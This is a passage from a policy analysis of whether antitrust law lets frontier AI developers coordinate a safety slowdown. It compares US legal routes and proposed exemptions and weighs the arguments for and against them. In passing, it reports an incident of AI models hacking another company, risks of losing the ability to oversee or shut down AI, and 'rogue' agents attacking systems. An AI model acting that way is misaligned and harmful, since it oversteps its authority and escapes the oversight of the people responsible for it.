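| United Kingdom | Similar to the EU | Yes, under similar conditions | Normally customers; all UK consumers for climate agreements | 10% of worldwide annual revenue |
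| China | A forbidden limit on output or new technology | Possibly, as a public interest, or if the government provides for it | Consumers must share the benefits under most exemptions | 10% of the previous year's sales |

None of these authorities can approve a pause on behalf of the others. Developers could try to exclude Europe from a delay in release, but selling a dangerous model there would defeat the purpose of withholding it elsewhere. They could not exclude Europe from a pause in training, because the same training run produces the model for every market.

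## Which legal routes could permit a joint slowdown?

In the United States, developers have several ways to reduce the antitrust risk of working together. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes allow more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Most of the work they allow is sharing and testing. Felstead favors four reforms to allow more. Congress could widen a statute that protects joint research, or create an exemption like the one for cybersecurity. The antitrust agencies could issue new guidelines, or encourage developers to submit their plans for review.

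To compare the routes, suppose four developers want to hold back their next models for three months because early tests suggest the models could help a novice make a biological weapon.

### Asking the government together

The developers do not need permission to lobby together for a pause. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases, antitrust law does not apply to genuine joint efforts to persuade the government to act, even if the companies hope to harm their competitors. In *Noerr* (1961), railroads had run a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt trucking companies. In *Pennington* (1965), large coal companies and a union had allegedly lobbied the Secretary of Labor for a minimum wage that smaller companies could not afford.

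The doctrine protects companies against federal agencies and private plaintiffs, and courts generally apply it to state antitrust claims too. It covers the request and any harm that the resulting law does to competition. It does not cover a private pause while the companies wait for an answer, which is why the Washington defense lawyers lost their case. It also does not protect shams, such as a series of baseless objections that a company files only to delay a rival's permit.

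The four developers could therefore jointly ask Congress to require three months of testing. But in settling on three months, they may be tempted to compare how long their own tests take and when their next models are due, which could be risky under antitrust law. They could avoid this by having outside researchers propose the length of the testing period.

### Business review letters and advisory opinions

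The FTC's advisory opinions serve the same purpose as the Justice Department's business review letters but offer slightly more protection. The commission can withdraw a formal opinion, but it will not act against a company for what the company did in good faith while relying on the opinion, provided the company disclosed all the relevant facts and stops promptly when told. Neither agency's answer binds the other agency, a state or a private plaintiff.

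The department has approved a safety exchange among competitors this way. In 2000 the Electric Power Research Institute, a nonprofit that does research for power companies, proposed a program for sharing information about cyberattacks. Companies would exchange good practices and warn one another about weaknesses in their systems. They would not discuss equipment prices or disclose their own prices, capacity or future plans. The department replied that it did not intend to challenge the program and that the program might lower costs for consumers.

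AI developers could make a similar request for a program to share jailbreaks. A request about the three-month delay would be much harder to grant, because the delay is itself an agreement about future plans.

Both procedures often take months, which a Just Security article calls too slow when companies urgently need to work together. The agencies can move faster if they choose. At the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, they promised to answer requests about public health projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information. In April 2020, the Justice Department cleared a plan by medical suppliers to help the government distribute protective equipment.

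In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a November survey of antitrust experts, two respondents suggested business review letters for AI safety work. One asked for "prompt (!)" responses, and the other wished for more confidence in today's agencies. Felstead suggests that the Justice Department could invite developers to apply instead of waiting for them.

Even a fast and favorable answer about a pause could hurt the companies. The department normally publishes both the request and its reply, so a customer who sued would have the companies' own description of their agreement.

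### New guidelines for collaboration

Guidelines can help every developer without a separate request for each project. The FTC and the Justice Department issued such guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000, but withdrew them as outdated in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, who later became the FTC's chair, dissented from the withdrawal, so Felstead thinks the commission may be willing to write new guidelines.

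On February 23, 2026, the two agencies opened a joint inquiry into what should replace the old text. Several groups responded by requesting guidance on AI. ITIF asked for guidance on information exchanges, the Mercatus Center on testing standards, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute on safety cooperation in general. Just Security lists similar requests from the research organization RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks, the Law Reform Institute and Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute.

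The agencies had issued no guidance on AI security by early August, according to Just Security. In mid-November, respondents to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey were still asking for it.

Cybersecurity provides a useful precedent. In April 2014 the two agencies found that lawyers' warnings had made some companies hesitant to share information about threats, so they issued a joint statement that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". The statement was a few pages long and did not need a vote in Congress. The agencies could issue a similar statement on AI, telling company lawyers that they do not object to warnings about jailbreaks or to shared tests for dangerous capabilities.

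Felstead would go further by adding an express safe harbor for AI safety research or a promise to assess it under the rule of reason. Restoring the 2000 guidelines would not be enough to protect the four developers' pause. The guidelines' safe harbor for joint research generally required at least three other independent research efforts with comparable resources and incentives. If five companies were at the frontier, two could work together and leave three competitors, but four would leave only one. The safe harbor also did not cover agreements that were illegal per se.

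Like a business review letter, guidelines do not bind states or private plaintiffs, though a judge may find them persuasive.

### Registering a research venture

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) is the strongest protection for joint research that developers can use without anyone's approval. Congress passed the original version in 1984, after companies complained that the threat of antitrust suits was holding back American technology. It protects joint ventures in three ways:

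1. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, including in cases under similar state laws.
2. If the companies file a notice, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages, not treble damages.
3. A defendant that wins may be able to recover its lawyers' fees, usually only if the claim was frivolous or made in bad faith.

The companies have 90 days after signing a written agreement to send the notice to the Justice Department and the FTC. The notice names the participants and describes the venture's aims, and the government publishes a summary. The companies do not have to wait for permission. The first protection applies even if they never file.

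If the act applied to the companies' conduct, single damages would reduce their liability from $360 million to $120 million in the earlier illustration of the *Buist* plaintiffs' theory.

Felstead thinks the act would probably cover joint red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and exchanges of technical benchmarks. But the act protects companies that make or perform "a contract", so a researcher who calls a rival about a newly found flaw may not be protected. According to Just Security, formal contracts often do not suit this kind of work.

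The act does not protect a pause. Its definition of a joint venture excludes agreements that restrict the "marketing, distribution, or provision" of a participant's products, which would cover a delayed release. It also excludes most agreements that restrict a participant's other research and development, which would cover a pause in training. A pause therefore remains subject to the ordinary antitrust rules, including the per se rule, though the exclusions do not themselves make it illegal.

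To fix this, Felstead would amend the act to allow limits on output that clearly reduce risk. The developers would have to agree on them through a transparent process, with a time limit and a way to review the decision. A specific event, such as the discovery of a dangerous capability, would have to trigger the limits.

That amendment might help less than it appears to. The act requires courts to judge a venture by "all relevant factors affecting competition", and under *Professional Engineers*, safety counts only if it benefits competition. The four developers would escape the per se rule but could still lose under the rule of reason. Congress would also have to direct judges to weigh the danger that the pause was meant to prevent.

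### An exemption for sharing, as in cybersecurity

Companies still had doubts about sharing information on cyberattacks after the agencies' 2014 statement, so 20 months later Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act exempts private companies from antitrust law when they exchange warnings about cyber threats, or help one another deal with them, for cybersecurity purposes. This protection is stronger than the NCRPA's because a qualifying exchange is not a violation at all. It applies in private suits, and under state antitrust laws to the extent that they are consistent with federal law.

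The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act already protects some information sharing among AI developers. If hackers try to break into Google's network to steal a model, Google can warn OpenAI about the method. It is less clear whether the act protects Google if it shares a finding that its own model gives accurate advice on growing a dangerous virus, because that is not a threat to a computer system. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the act covers certain AI safety research, but recommends that Congress say so explicitly.

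The act has also become less dependable. It expired in September 2025, and Congress revived it that November for only a few months. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (June 2026) describes a draft bill by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that would extend the act through fiscal year 2035. The article also notes that political objections had helped to hold up a long-term renewal. A company that wants to rely on the exemption should first check that it is in force.

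The Law Reform Institute modeled an AI exemption on the act in a draft dated May 30, 2025. Felstead, who supports the idea, quotes the draft's main provision, under which companies could exchange information or assistance about a "frontier model risk" to prevent, investigate or mitigate it. The provision did not mention delays, so the four developers could have told one another about the biological danger and helped one another fix it, but could not safely have agreed to wait.

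### A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act

The president already has a power that resembles the waiver Amodei requested. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute for mobilizing industry, lets the president invite companies to make a "voluntary agreement" to help provide for the national defense. Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defense against suits under federal antitrust law and similar state laws, whether the plaintiff is a government or a customer. Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it, but this section does not.

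The president must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense or to preparations for it. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC's chair, must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the agreement's purpose. Officials run the meetings and keep a record, and the government must actively supervise the agreement. An agreement lasts up to five years unless the government renews it.

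The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power during the pandemic to let competing companies coordinate the manufacture and distribution of medical supplies. It held a public meeting on a draft agreement in May 2020, and the agreement took effect in August. A process that long might outlast a three-month pause, so developers would need an agreement in place before anyone found a dangerous model.

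The Defense Production Act defines national defense broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. An agreement to share tests of whether AI models could attack this infrastructure would fit that definition well. An agreement to stop training is less certain to qualify, because the government has mostly used the act to get companies to produce more. Section 708 does not require agreements to increase production, but a plaintiff could argue that Congress never meant it to authorize a halt.

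This route would solve the developers' main problem under *Professional Engineers*, because the government would approve the pause for reasons of national defense and the companies would not have to show a benefit to competition. But the companies cannot start the process themselves, because the president has to want the agreement. The Trump administration called their request for an exemption "moat-digging", in the words of Law360's headline. A developer could also refuse to join.

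### The proposed exemption for joint delays

On July 23, 2026, two Democrats, Senator Adam Schiff and Representative George Whitesides, and two Republicans, Senator Jim Banks and Representative Bob Latta, introduced a bill that would explicitly allow competing developers to delay models together. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect exchanges of information and assistance, as well as agreements to delay or limit the "release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI.

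The protection applies only to six kinds of risk:

- theft, copying or development of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that seriously threatens national security
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- loss of the ability to oversee, control or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these harms
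- unauthorized access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

The four developers' pause would fit the second category. A slowdown to prevent runaway self-improvement might fit the fifth. The exemption would not cover a slowdown to prevent mass unemployment or to give society more time to adapt.

The developers would have to send the Justice Department a written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction before they began. They would not need its approval, and the bill sets no waiting period, so they could stop work as soon as they had filed. The bill also sets no limit on how long a delay could last. The notice would be confidential, so customers might not learn that it existed.

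A customer who learned of the pause could still sue. The exemption is an affirmative defense, so the companies have to prove it. Each would have to show that it had probably acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a covered risk, with at most an insubstantial part of its conduct serving other aims. Suppose three of the developers paused because of the test results, while the fourth was glad of the extra time because its model was behind schedule. The fourth could lose the exemption if its emails revealed this. Even the others might have to hand over internal documents and wait for a trial to prove their motives.

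The attorney general could also ask a court to stop an exempt pause by showing that it was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. Because those risks include dangerous AI development by China, the government could argue that an American pause would help Chinese developers catch up. The court's decision might then depend on evidence about Chinese laboratories that the American companies did not have.

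The bill's protection for sharing expressly does not permit price fixing, market allocation, boycotts or monopolization, but the bill does not repeat this exclusion for joint delays. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a one-page summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists all four as conduct that "stays illegal" without drawing that distinction. The difference could matter if developers agreed to release a model only to selected customers, since an excluded company might call that a boycott and the developers might call it a limit on deployment. The excluded company could still argue that the agreement lacked the exclusive safety purpose the bill requires.

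For state law, the bill uses the definition in the 2015 cybersecurity act and adds that state antitrust laws count as consistent "to the extent they do not conflict". This wording seems designed to extend the exemption to state claims, but a plaintiff could argue that a stricter state law does conflict and so falls outside the exemption. Expressly overriding such laws would be safer.

The exemption would be of little use to the companies in *Buist*. The alleged agreement dates from September 2026, when Congress had not passed the bill, so they could not have filed a notice under it.

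### What happened in Congress

The sponsors first tried to attach the exemption to larger legislation. On June 18, 2026, Latta offered the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), apparently for the House version of the annual defense bill. The amendment was weaker than the July bill because it protected companies that exchanged information or assistance while "coordinating strategies" to delay AI, but did not clearly protect the resulting agreement. The July bill removed that doubt by covering companies that "coordinate or enter into agreements".

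Under the June text, companies had to notify the FTC as well as the attorney general. Either could defeat the exemption by determining that the companies were not acting in good faith or were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". A new administration could have used that power against a pause its predecessor had accepted. The July bill leaves these questions to a court.

In the Senate, supporters had at one stage secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the defense bill, Gold (2026) reported on September 17 in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. The two chambers still had to agree on a final text.

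The separate July bill had broad support. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists endorsers including Google, the Future of Life Institute and the America First Policy Institute. Google is the only frontier developer on the list. Most of the sponsors' statements concern foreign theft of American models, although the announcement also mentions joint delays.

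The American Institute of Physics (AIP), which tracks science legislation, lists no action after introduction for either the Senate bill, S. 5105 (AIP, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026*, 2026), or the House bill, H.R. 9914. It lists nine cosponsors for the House bill, five Republicans and four Democrats. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, wrote on September 16 that the window for passing AI legislation before the November elections was "essentially shut". As of December 5, there was no report that Congress had enacted an AI antitrust exemption. If the bills do not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, they will expire and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

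### A law that orders the pause

Congress could order each developer to stop, instead of letting them agree to stop. Section 1 forbids agreements, and a company that obeys a law has not agreed on anything with its competitors. The Supreme Court applied this reasoning in *Fisher v. Berkeley* (1986), in which landlords challenged the city's rent controls as price fixing. The controls limited what competing landlords could charge, but the city had imposed them, and the Court held that a government restraint does not become an agreement simply because of its "coercive effect upon parties who must obey the law".

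The government has to make the decision itself. In *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), California required wine producers to file price schedules and punished wholesalers that sold for less. The Court struck down the scheme because the producers chose the prices and the state only enforced them. A state law that ordered developers to pause for three months would resemble the rent controls, but one that ordered them to pause for however long they agreed among themselves would look more like the wine scheme. Congress has more freedom than a state because it can change the Sherman Act, but it would still have to make clear that it was authorizing a private agreement.

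Informal encouragement from officials would not make a joint slowdown legal. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies had bought up surplus gasoline to support prices and argued that federal officials had known about it. The Court held that such knowledge or tacit approval gave the companies no immunity, because they had not obtained approval in the way Congress required. AI developers could make the same mistake with the 2026 executive order, which according to Just Security calls for a voluntary 30-day government review of new frontier models before release. If the four developers agreed to give the government 90 days, they could not defend the agreement by saying that officials had welcomed it.

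A mandate can also cover a company that refuses to join and penalize early release, neither of which private developers can lawfully do themselves. In a private contract, a penalty for early release would look like cartel discipline. A mandate also avoids much of the difficulty with foreign competition law, because Article 101 likewise applies to agreements, not to companies that separately obey a statute.

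Lawmakers had proposed some powers of this kind by the end of 2026. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm". Its sponsors cited an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. An order to shut down one system would not by itself stop other developers from continuing. The waiting period in Amodei's November outline would apply to every frontier developer, so it comes closer to a general slowdown.

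States could act too, unless Congress prevents them. The Trahan–Obernolte draft would override state AI laws for three years, which might close that route.

| Route | Who has to act | What it could cover | Who could still sue over a joint delay? | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint lobbying | The companies alone | Requests for a law, an order or an exemption | Anyone, if the companies also delay together | None | Protects the request, not a private pause |
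| Business review letter or FTC opinion | Justice Department or FTC | One specific plan, most likely for sharing or testing | States, private plaintiffs and the other agency | Often months, but a week for some requests in 2020 | A published request can help prove an agreement |
| New collaboration guidelines | Justice Department and FTC | Sharing and testing | States and private plaintiffs | Inquiry opened in February 2026 | The agencies can withdraw them |
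| NCRPA | The companies, which file a notice to get single damages | Joint research and testing under a contract | Anyone | Notice due within 90 days of signing | Excludes limits on products and on other research |
| Exemption for sharing | Congress | Information and assistance | Anyone | The 2015 act followed agency guidance by 20 months | Does not cover delay |
| Defense Production Act agreement | The president and the attorney general | Sharing, testing and possibly delay | Anyone, but the companies have a defense if they keep to the approved terms | About three months from public meeting to final agreement in 2020 | The president has to want it |
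| Schiff–Banks exemption | Congress, after which the companies notify the Justice Department | Sharing, testing and delay for six kinds of risk | Anyone, but the companies win if they prove an exclusive safety purpose | Once enacted, a delay could start as soon as the companies file a notice | Companies may have to prove their motives in court |
| Mandatory pause | Congress, or an agency or state with the power to order it | Whatever the law requires | Nobody would have a good Section 1 claim over the required conduct | Depends on the legislature | Does not protect anything extra that the companies agree |

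## Should AI developers get an antitrust exemption?

Much of the dispute over "the exemption" comes from people discussing different proposals. In September Amodei asked for a waiver for certain safety conversations. The Schiff–Banks bill would also protect agreements to delay models, but only to reduce six kinds of risk. According to Law360, AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a "broad exemption" that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. Some good objections to the broad exemption may not apply to the waiver.

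### Would it protect the companies already in the lead?

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, responded at Georgetown University on September 15, three days after Amodei's first essay. He said that companies asking for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time made "all of my alarm bells go off" (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought they were seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He did not name Anthropic, and he said he was giving his personal opinion.

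Ferguson was most suspicious of the combination, and there is a sound economic reason for that. If four leading developers slow down together, a fifth can take their customers by going faster, which limits how long the four can hold back. Suppose a new law then makes every developer spend $200 million a year on audits. A company with $20 billion in revenue spends 1% of it, but a startup with $400 million spends half. If the startup leaves the market, the four can slow down without losing customers to it.

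Supporters can reply that Congress could spare small developers the most expensive rules, or pass an exemption without any new regulation. But a slowdown that doesn't bind newcomers may not protect the public. If the four pause because their models could help someone make a biological weapon, a fifth company that builds an equally capable model defeats the purpose. Applying the slowdown to newcomers as well would create a barrier to entry.

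It also matters whether an agreement limits the rate of progress or the level of capability. Suppose the leader's model scores 100 on a capability measure, a smaller rival's scores 80, and both normally improve by 10 points a month. If both halve their speed, the gap is still 20 points after six months. If they instead agree not to exceed 100 for six months, the rival catches up in two. The leader would keep its customers and revenue, but it could not easily use a ceiling to preserve its technical lead. Altman and Brockman's capability limits are closer to a ceiling. Ferguson's criticism applies more to Amodei's September proposal, which would limit the rate of progress.

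### Could safety be a pretext?

In a November survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, one antitrust expert warned of a long history of "anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". For example, steel conduit makers recruited voters to keep plastic out of the electrical code. Yildirim (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that the AI companies' worries about antitrust were making many people suspicious of their motives.

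AI developers could profit from an agreement to stop development even if their safety concerns are sincere. Suppose a developer earns $500 million a month from its current model and spends $400 million a month developing the next one. If it stops development alone, it saves the $400 million but may lose customers to rivals with newer models. If all its rivals stop too, it saves the money and probably keeps the customers. A developer would therefore have reason to ask for an exemption whether it feared its next model or only wanted to stop paying for it, so the request alone wouldn't show which motive it had.

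The Schiff–Banks bill deals with this by making each company prove that it acted for the exclusive purpose of reducing a covered risk. That requirement might catch a company that invented its safety concern, but many executives would probably be both frightened by the test results and relieved to have more time. Congress could make motives matter less by reducing the profit from a pause, for example by forbidding participants to raise prices during the pause or requiring them to spend the money they save on safety research. Companies that mainly wanted a rest from competition would then have less reason to join.

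### Who should set the pace?

Two Republican senators rejected an exemption on the same day as Ferguson's speech, during a Judiciary Committee hearing with the director of the FBI. *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’* (Mark, 2026) reposts a Politico item that quotes their remarks. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, accused AI executives of seeking control of the government to "lock in our monopoly status". He added, "if you're about to destroy the world, how about, don't." Josh Hawley said he would never let "a small group of three or four" of the most powerful companies in history "collude together".

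Cruz is right that any developer may lawfully stop by itself. The usual reply is that this achieves little if others continue. An article in Lawfare adds a psychological reason why no developer stops first. Each may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that the world is safer if it stays ahead.

Hawley's objection is harder to answer. Supporters of an exemption can say that a handful of companies already decide how fast AI develops, and that an exemption would only let them choose to go slower. But customers who dislike one company's choice can now go to another, and they would lose that option if the leading developers chose together. Neither customers nor voters would then have any say in when the companies start again.

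Hawley does want new AI regulation. He called for it at a hearing on September 30, where he also promoted a plan to make technology companies liable for attacks by their AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). This put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. Liability could slow developers down without any agreement between them, because the prospect of a court judgment for releasing an unsafe model could make waiting the better choice, as the contract penalty did in Askell and colleagues' model. Liability would work less well for a catastrophe so large that the company could not pay for the damage.

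Other critics also prefer public rules. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request "a ruse", but it does not reject safety talks and discusses how to structure them until "real leadership arrives in Washington". One of the Chamber's experts wanted "ex ante regulation" (rules that apply before any harm occurs), arguing that the major developers had already shown that they lack the right incentives.

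Regulation has a practical advantage over an exemption because it can bind a company that does not want to slow down. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024), a commentary from a think tank whose donors include Microsoft, argues that a voluntary safety code is only as good as its weakest member and cannot be enforced. It recommends that companies and civil society develop standards under government supervision, with continuing checks on compliance. One of its models is the industry-led body that writes rules to prevent blackouts under the oversight of a federal energy regulator.

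Supporters of an exemption answer that regulation may come too late. According to Godoy, Amodei said in September that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet in as little as six months. Someone who believes that could want both regulation and an exemption to use in the meantime. But an exemption also needs an act of Congress. Once passed, it could take effect faster than a full system of regulation, since nobody would have to write detailed rules or set up an agency.

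Some officials doubt that AI development should slow down at all, or think that competition is part of the remedy. In March Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the White House's National Economic Council, argued that antitrust enforcers should be wary of intervening in a healthy AI market. He said the country was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs", whose models overtook one another every week (Bloomberg Law, *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says*, 2026). Supporters of a pause see that weekly contest as the danger. In September the EU's antitrust chief said that competition mitigates the risks of AI (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). That is plausible for faults that customers notice, such as false answers, because they can switch to a better product, but less plausible for a weapon that harms people who never used the model.

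### The case for a narrow exemption

The first argument for an exemption is that uncertainty about the law can deter companies from lawful conduct. Brookings quotes the Supreme Court's concern in the *Gypsum* case that businesses afraid of criminal punishment would avoid "salutary and procompetitive conduct" close to the legal limit. According to an article in Lawfare, this effect is especially dangerous in AI, where competition already rewards companies for cutting corners on safety.

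A narrow exemption for sharing information, like the one Congress passed in 2015 for information about cyberattacks, would do customers very little harm, because developers would still compete on price, quality and release dates.

Opponents can reply that developers are managing without an exemption. Miller's article on the existing legal routes supports this, as does the joint work that OpenAI's Chris Lehane confirmed in September. But Lehane did not say what the companies left out on their lawyers' advice. Three days after he spoke, the *Buist* plaintiffs sued (Euronews, *For once, Big Tech agreed on something*, 2026), which will probably make other companies' lawyers more cautious.

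Supporters of an exemption for delay cannot present it as a clarification, because developers already have good reason to think that the law forbids a joint pause. They have to persuade Congress that the danger is serious enough to justify giving up some competition. The Supreme Court told the National Society of Professional Engineers in 1978 to take that kind of argument to Congress.

### Guidance without an exemption

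Most of the experts the Chamber quotes took a position between these two. The Chamber, a business lobby, assembled the panel and describes it as politically diverse. It asked how antitrust law should treat competing AI companies that agree that safety requires "slowing or coordinating the rollout of new capabilities". The experts could answer that existing principles are enough, or that "an exemption or guidance is needed".

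The Chamber published seven answers without names:

- Two experts wanted no special treatment. One was the supporter of regulation. The other conceded that legal fears might discourage useful cooperation, but thought a standard-setting organization could deal with safety under current law.
- Four wanted guidance from the agencies and no exemption, which the Chamber calls the most common view. One of them wrote "please, no exemption" and doubted that Congress could produce a coherent one.
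- One would accept either an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination, to avoid a "slippery slope".

The experts' reasoning is useful, but their answers do not show what antitrust lawyers in general think. The result is also harder to interpret because the second option combined an exemption with guidance. One expert who leaned toward the first option wanted much the same thing as another who voted for the second.

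Brookings also favored guidance in 2024, when it urged the agencies to say that cooperation on AI safety is "not only allowed, but also expected".

Guidance would help with shared tests and warnings but would do little for a slowdown, which is what the Chamber asked about. One of its experts pointed out that *Professional Engineers* arguably prevents agencies and courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. If so, the agencies can explain which cooperation is lawful, but they can't make a pause lawful. Brookings proposed that safety cooperation should not affect "prices, output, or competitive intensity", which would exclude a pause.

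The same expert preferred guidance to a statute because agencies can easily revise or withdraw it when technology changes. That flexibility is also the main drawback for a company about to rely on the guidance.

### How much are official remarks worth?

No federal official quoted so far has promised developers anything. In April Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said his team discussed AI companies' information-sharing and collaboration "every single day". He was open to "creative solutions" as long as the division kept "cracking down on unlawful collaborations". Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that he would not comment on the arrangement under which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic share information about copying. His remarks do not rule out a request for a business review letter or indicate how the division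 would answer one.

Assefi's remarks also lost some of their value within months. By midyear, Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward had taken direct oversight of the division without a formal announcement, according to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*. In September, Woodward said it would be "blatantly unconstitutional" for the department's leaders merely to defer to unelected officials (Law360's *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role*). A developer that negotiates with the division's career lawyers should therefore expect political appointees to make the final decision.

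Godoy reports that Ferguson's remarks in September were the first public sign of how the administration saw Amodei's request, but Ferguson added that President Trump would set federal AI policy. His remarks also did not rule out new collaboration guidelines, which his 2024 dissent suggests he might support. Law360 reports that a senior US official said that month that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether these were a problem.

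By October the administration's tone was harsher. Law360 reported that the administration had called the companies' request "moat-digging"; a "moat" is investors' slang for anything that protects a business from competitors. The headline attributes the phrase to the administration without naming an official. The phrase is stronger evidence of the administration's attitude than Ferguson's personal view is, but it only criticizes a request, and no agency has ruled on a specific plan.

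Trump and his adviser David Sacks have criticized regulation. Trump rejected the September calls for it. In December, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Regulatory capture is also half of Ferguson's complaint. These criticisms don't show how Trump or Sacks would respond to an exemption that came without new regulation.

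Republicans in Congress are also divided. Cruz and Hawley oppose an exemption, but several of their colleagues back the Schiff–Banks bill.

Assurances from the FTC have become less reliable. Congress designed the commission to be partly independent of the president, but a Supreme Court decision has left it as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*. Developers could once hope that if one agency reversed its position for political reasons, the other would not. Now a single White House decision could end both agencies' assurances, and a company that relied on them might have to abandon a pause halfway through. But a president who favored safety cooperation could also get both agencies to issue guidance quickly.

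Even if the White House supported coordination among AI developers, states could still bring their own antitrust cases. Earlier in 2026, the Justice Department settled its monopoly case against Live Nation, the owner of Ticketmaster. A group of states continued the case, and in April a federal jury found that the company had broken the law, Semafor reports.

### Conditions that would answer the critics

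A statute could meet many of the objections by attaching conditions to the exemption. Some of these conditions already appear in other laws or in the Schiff–Banks bill, but no single proposal contains them all.

1. The exemption would cover only named dangers, such as substantial help with biological weapons, and only the work that creates them. A company could postpone the model that failed a test, but could not agree to develop everything more slowly.
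2. The companies would file a public notice, unlike the confidential one in the Schiff–Banks bill, naming the participants, the general type of danger, and the dates on which the delay starts and ends. They would give the technical details to the government in confidence, so that the notice did not help anyone build a weapon.
3. Government observers would attend every meeting, keep a record, and be able to stop the discussion. Each company would give its release schedule to the observers and not to its rivals.
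4. Any developer could join on the same terms, and none would have to. Members could not punish an outsider, for instance by asking cloud companies to refuse its business.
5. Each delay would end after a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, unless the government found that the danger remained. The exemption itself would also expire after a few years, so that Congress had to review it, but would continue to protect what companies had done while it was in force.
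6. The companies could not discuss prices, customers, wages or unrelated products, even while planning a joint delay.

These conditions would largely answer the complaint about pretext. A company using safety as an excuse to slow down would have to describe the danger publicly, talk in front of officials, and stop after three months unless the government agreed the danger was real. The conditions would also narrow the gap between the broad exemption that Law360 describes and the waiver that Amodei requested.

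Safeguards would not satisfy someone who objects to any agreement on output. Even if companies never mention prices, agreeing on a delay means deciding when products will come out. If officials collect the schedules and choose the end date, rivals learn less about one another, but customers wait just as long.

Open membership helps only a little with Ferguson's concern. A small developer gains little by joining a pause and probably cares more about being free to catch up. If the law leaves it free to do so, the exemption does not protect the leaders from competition, but the pause may fail for the reason Brookings gave, that a voluntary arrangement is as weak as its weakest member.

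The observers could create a new problem. An administration that decides whether a delay may continue has power over the companies that want it to continue, and could use that power to reward its friends. Because both federal agencies answer to the White House, Congress might want a court to review the decision, or might give state attorneys general a copy of every notice and the right to object.

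The conditions also strengthen the argument for regulation. If officials have to confirm that a danger justifies keeping four companies' models off the market for more than 90 days, Congress could let them order every developer to stop at that point. The exemption would then matter mainly during the first 90 days, after developers have seen an alarming result but before officials have had time to judge it.

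## Does antitrust law keep the AI race going?

An exemption would slow AI development only if antitrust law is what now stops developers from slowing down together. Showing that the law discourages safety cooperation in general is easier but not enough, because companies with an exemption could share many more test results and still release every model on the same date.

### What developers and their employees report

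Just Security's August 2026 article makes the strongest claim for the law's influence, calling antitrust fears "a central factor deterring AI developers from collaborating", both on reducing risks and on taking enough time to vet new models. It acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also play a part.

Some of the evidence is in public statements by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which have all asked for government action and suggested that antitrust concerns hinder cooperation. Anthropic first asked for guidance in June 2023, three years before it offered to slow down, so it did not invent the problem in 2026 to excuse its failure to pause.

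The rest of the evidence comes from employees of some leading developers, who often say off the record that their companies' lawyers worry about antitrust risk and that this is a central reason for the lack of cooperation. But the article does not name the employees or say how many there were, and it gives no example of a project that the lawyers stopped. The explanation is also convenient, because it lets employees blame the legal department without criticizing the chief executive and lets the company seem willing to slow down. Hanley and Rao, who call the request for an exemption a ruse, would expect to hear such accounts whether or not they were true. Outsiders can't easily check, because legal advice is usually confidential. The accounts are still plausible, since a careful lawyer would give much the same advice under current law.

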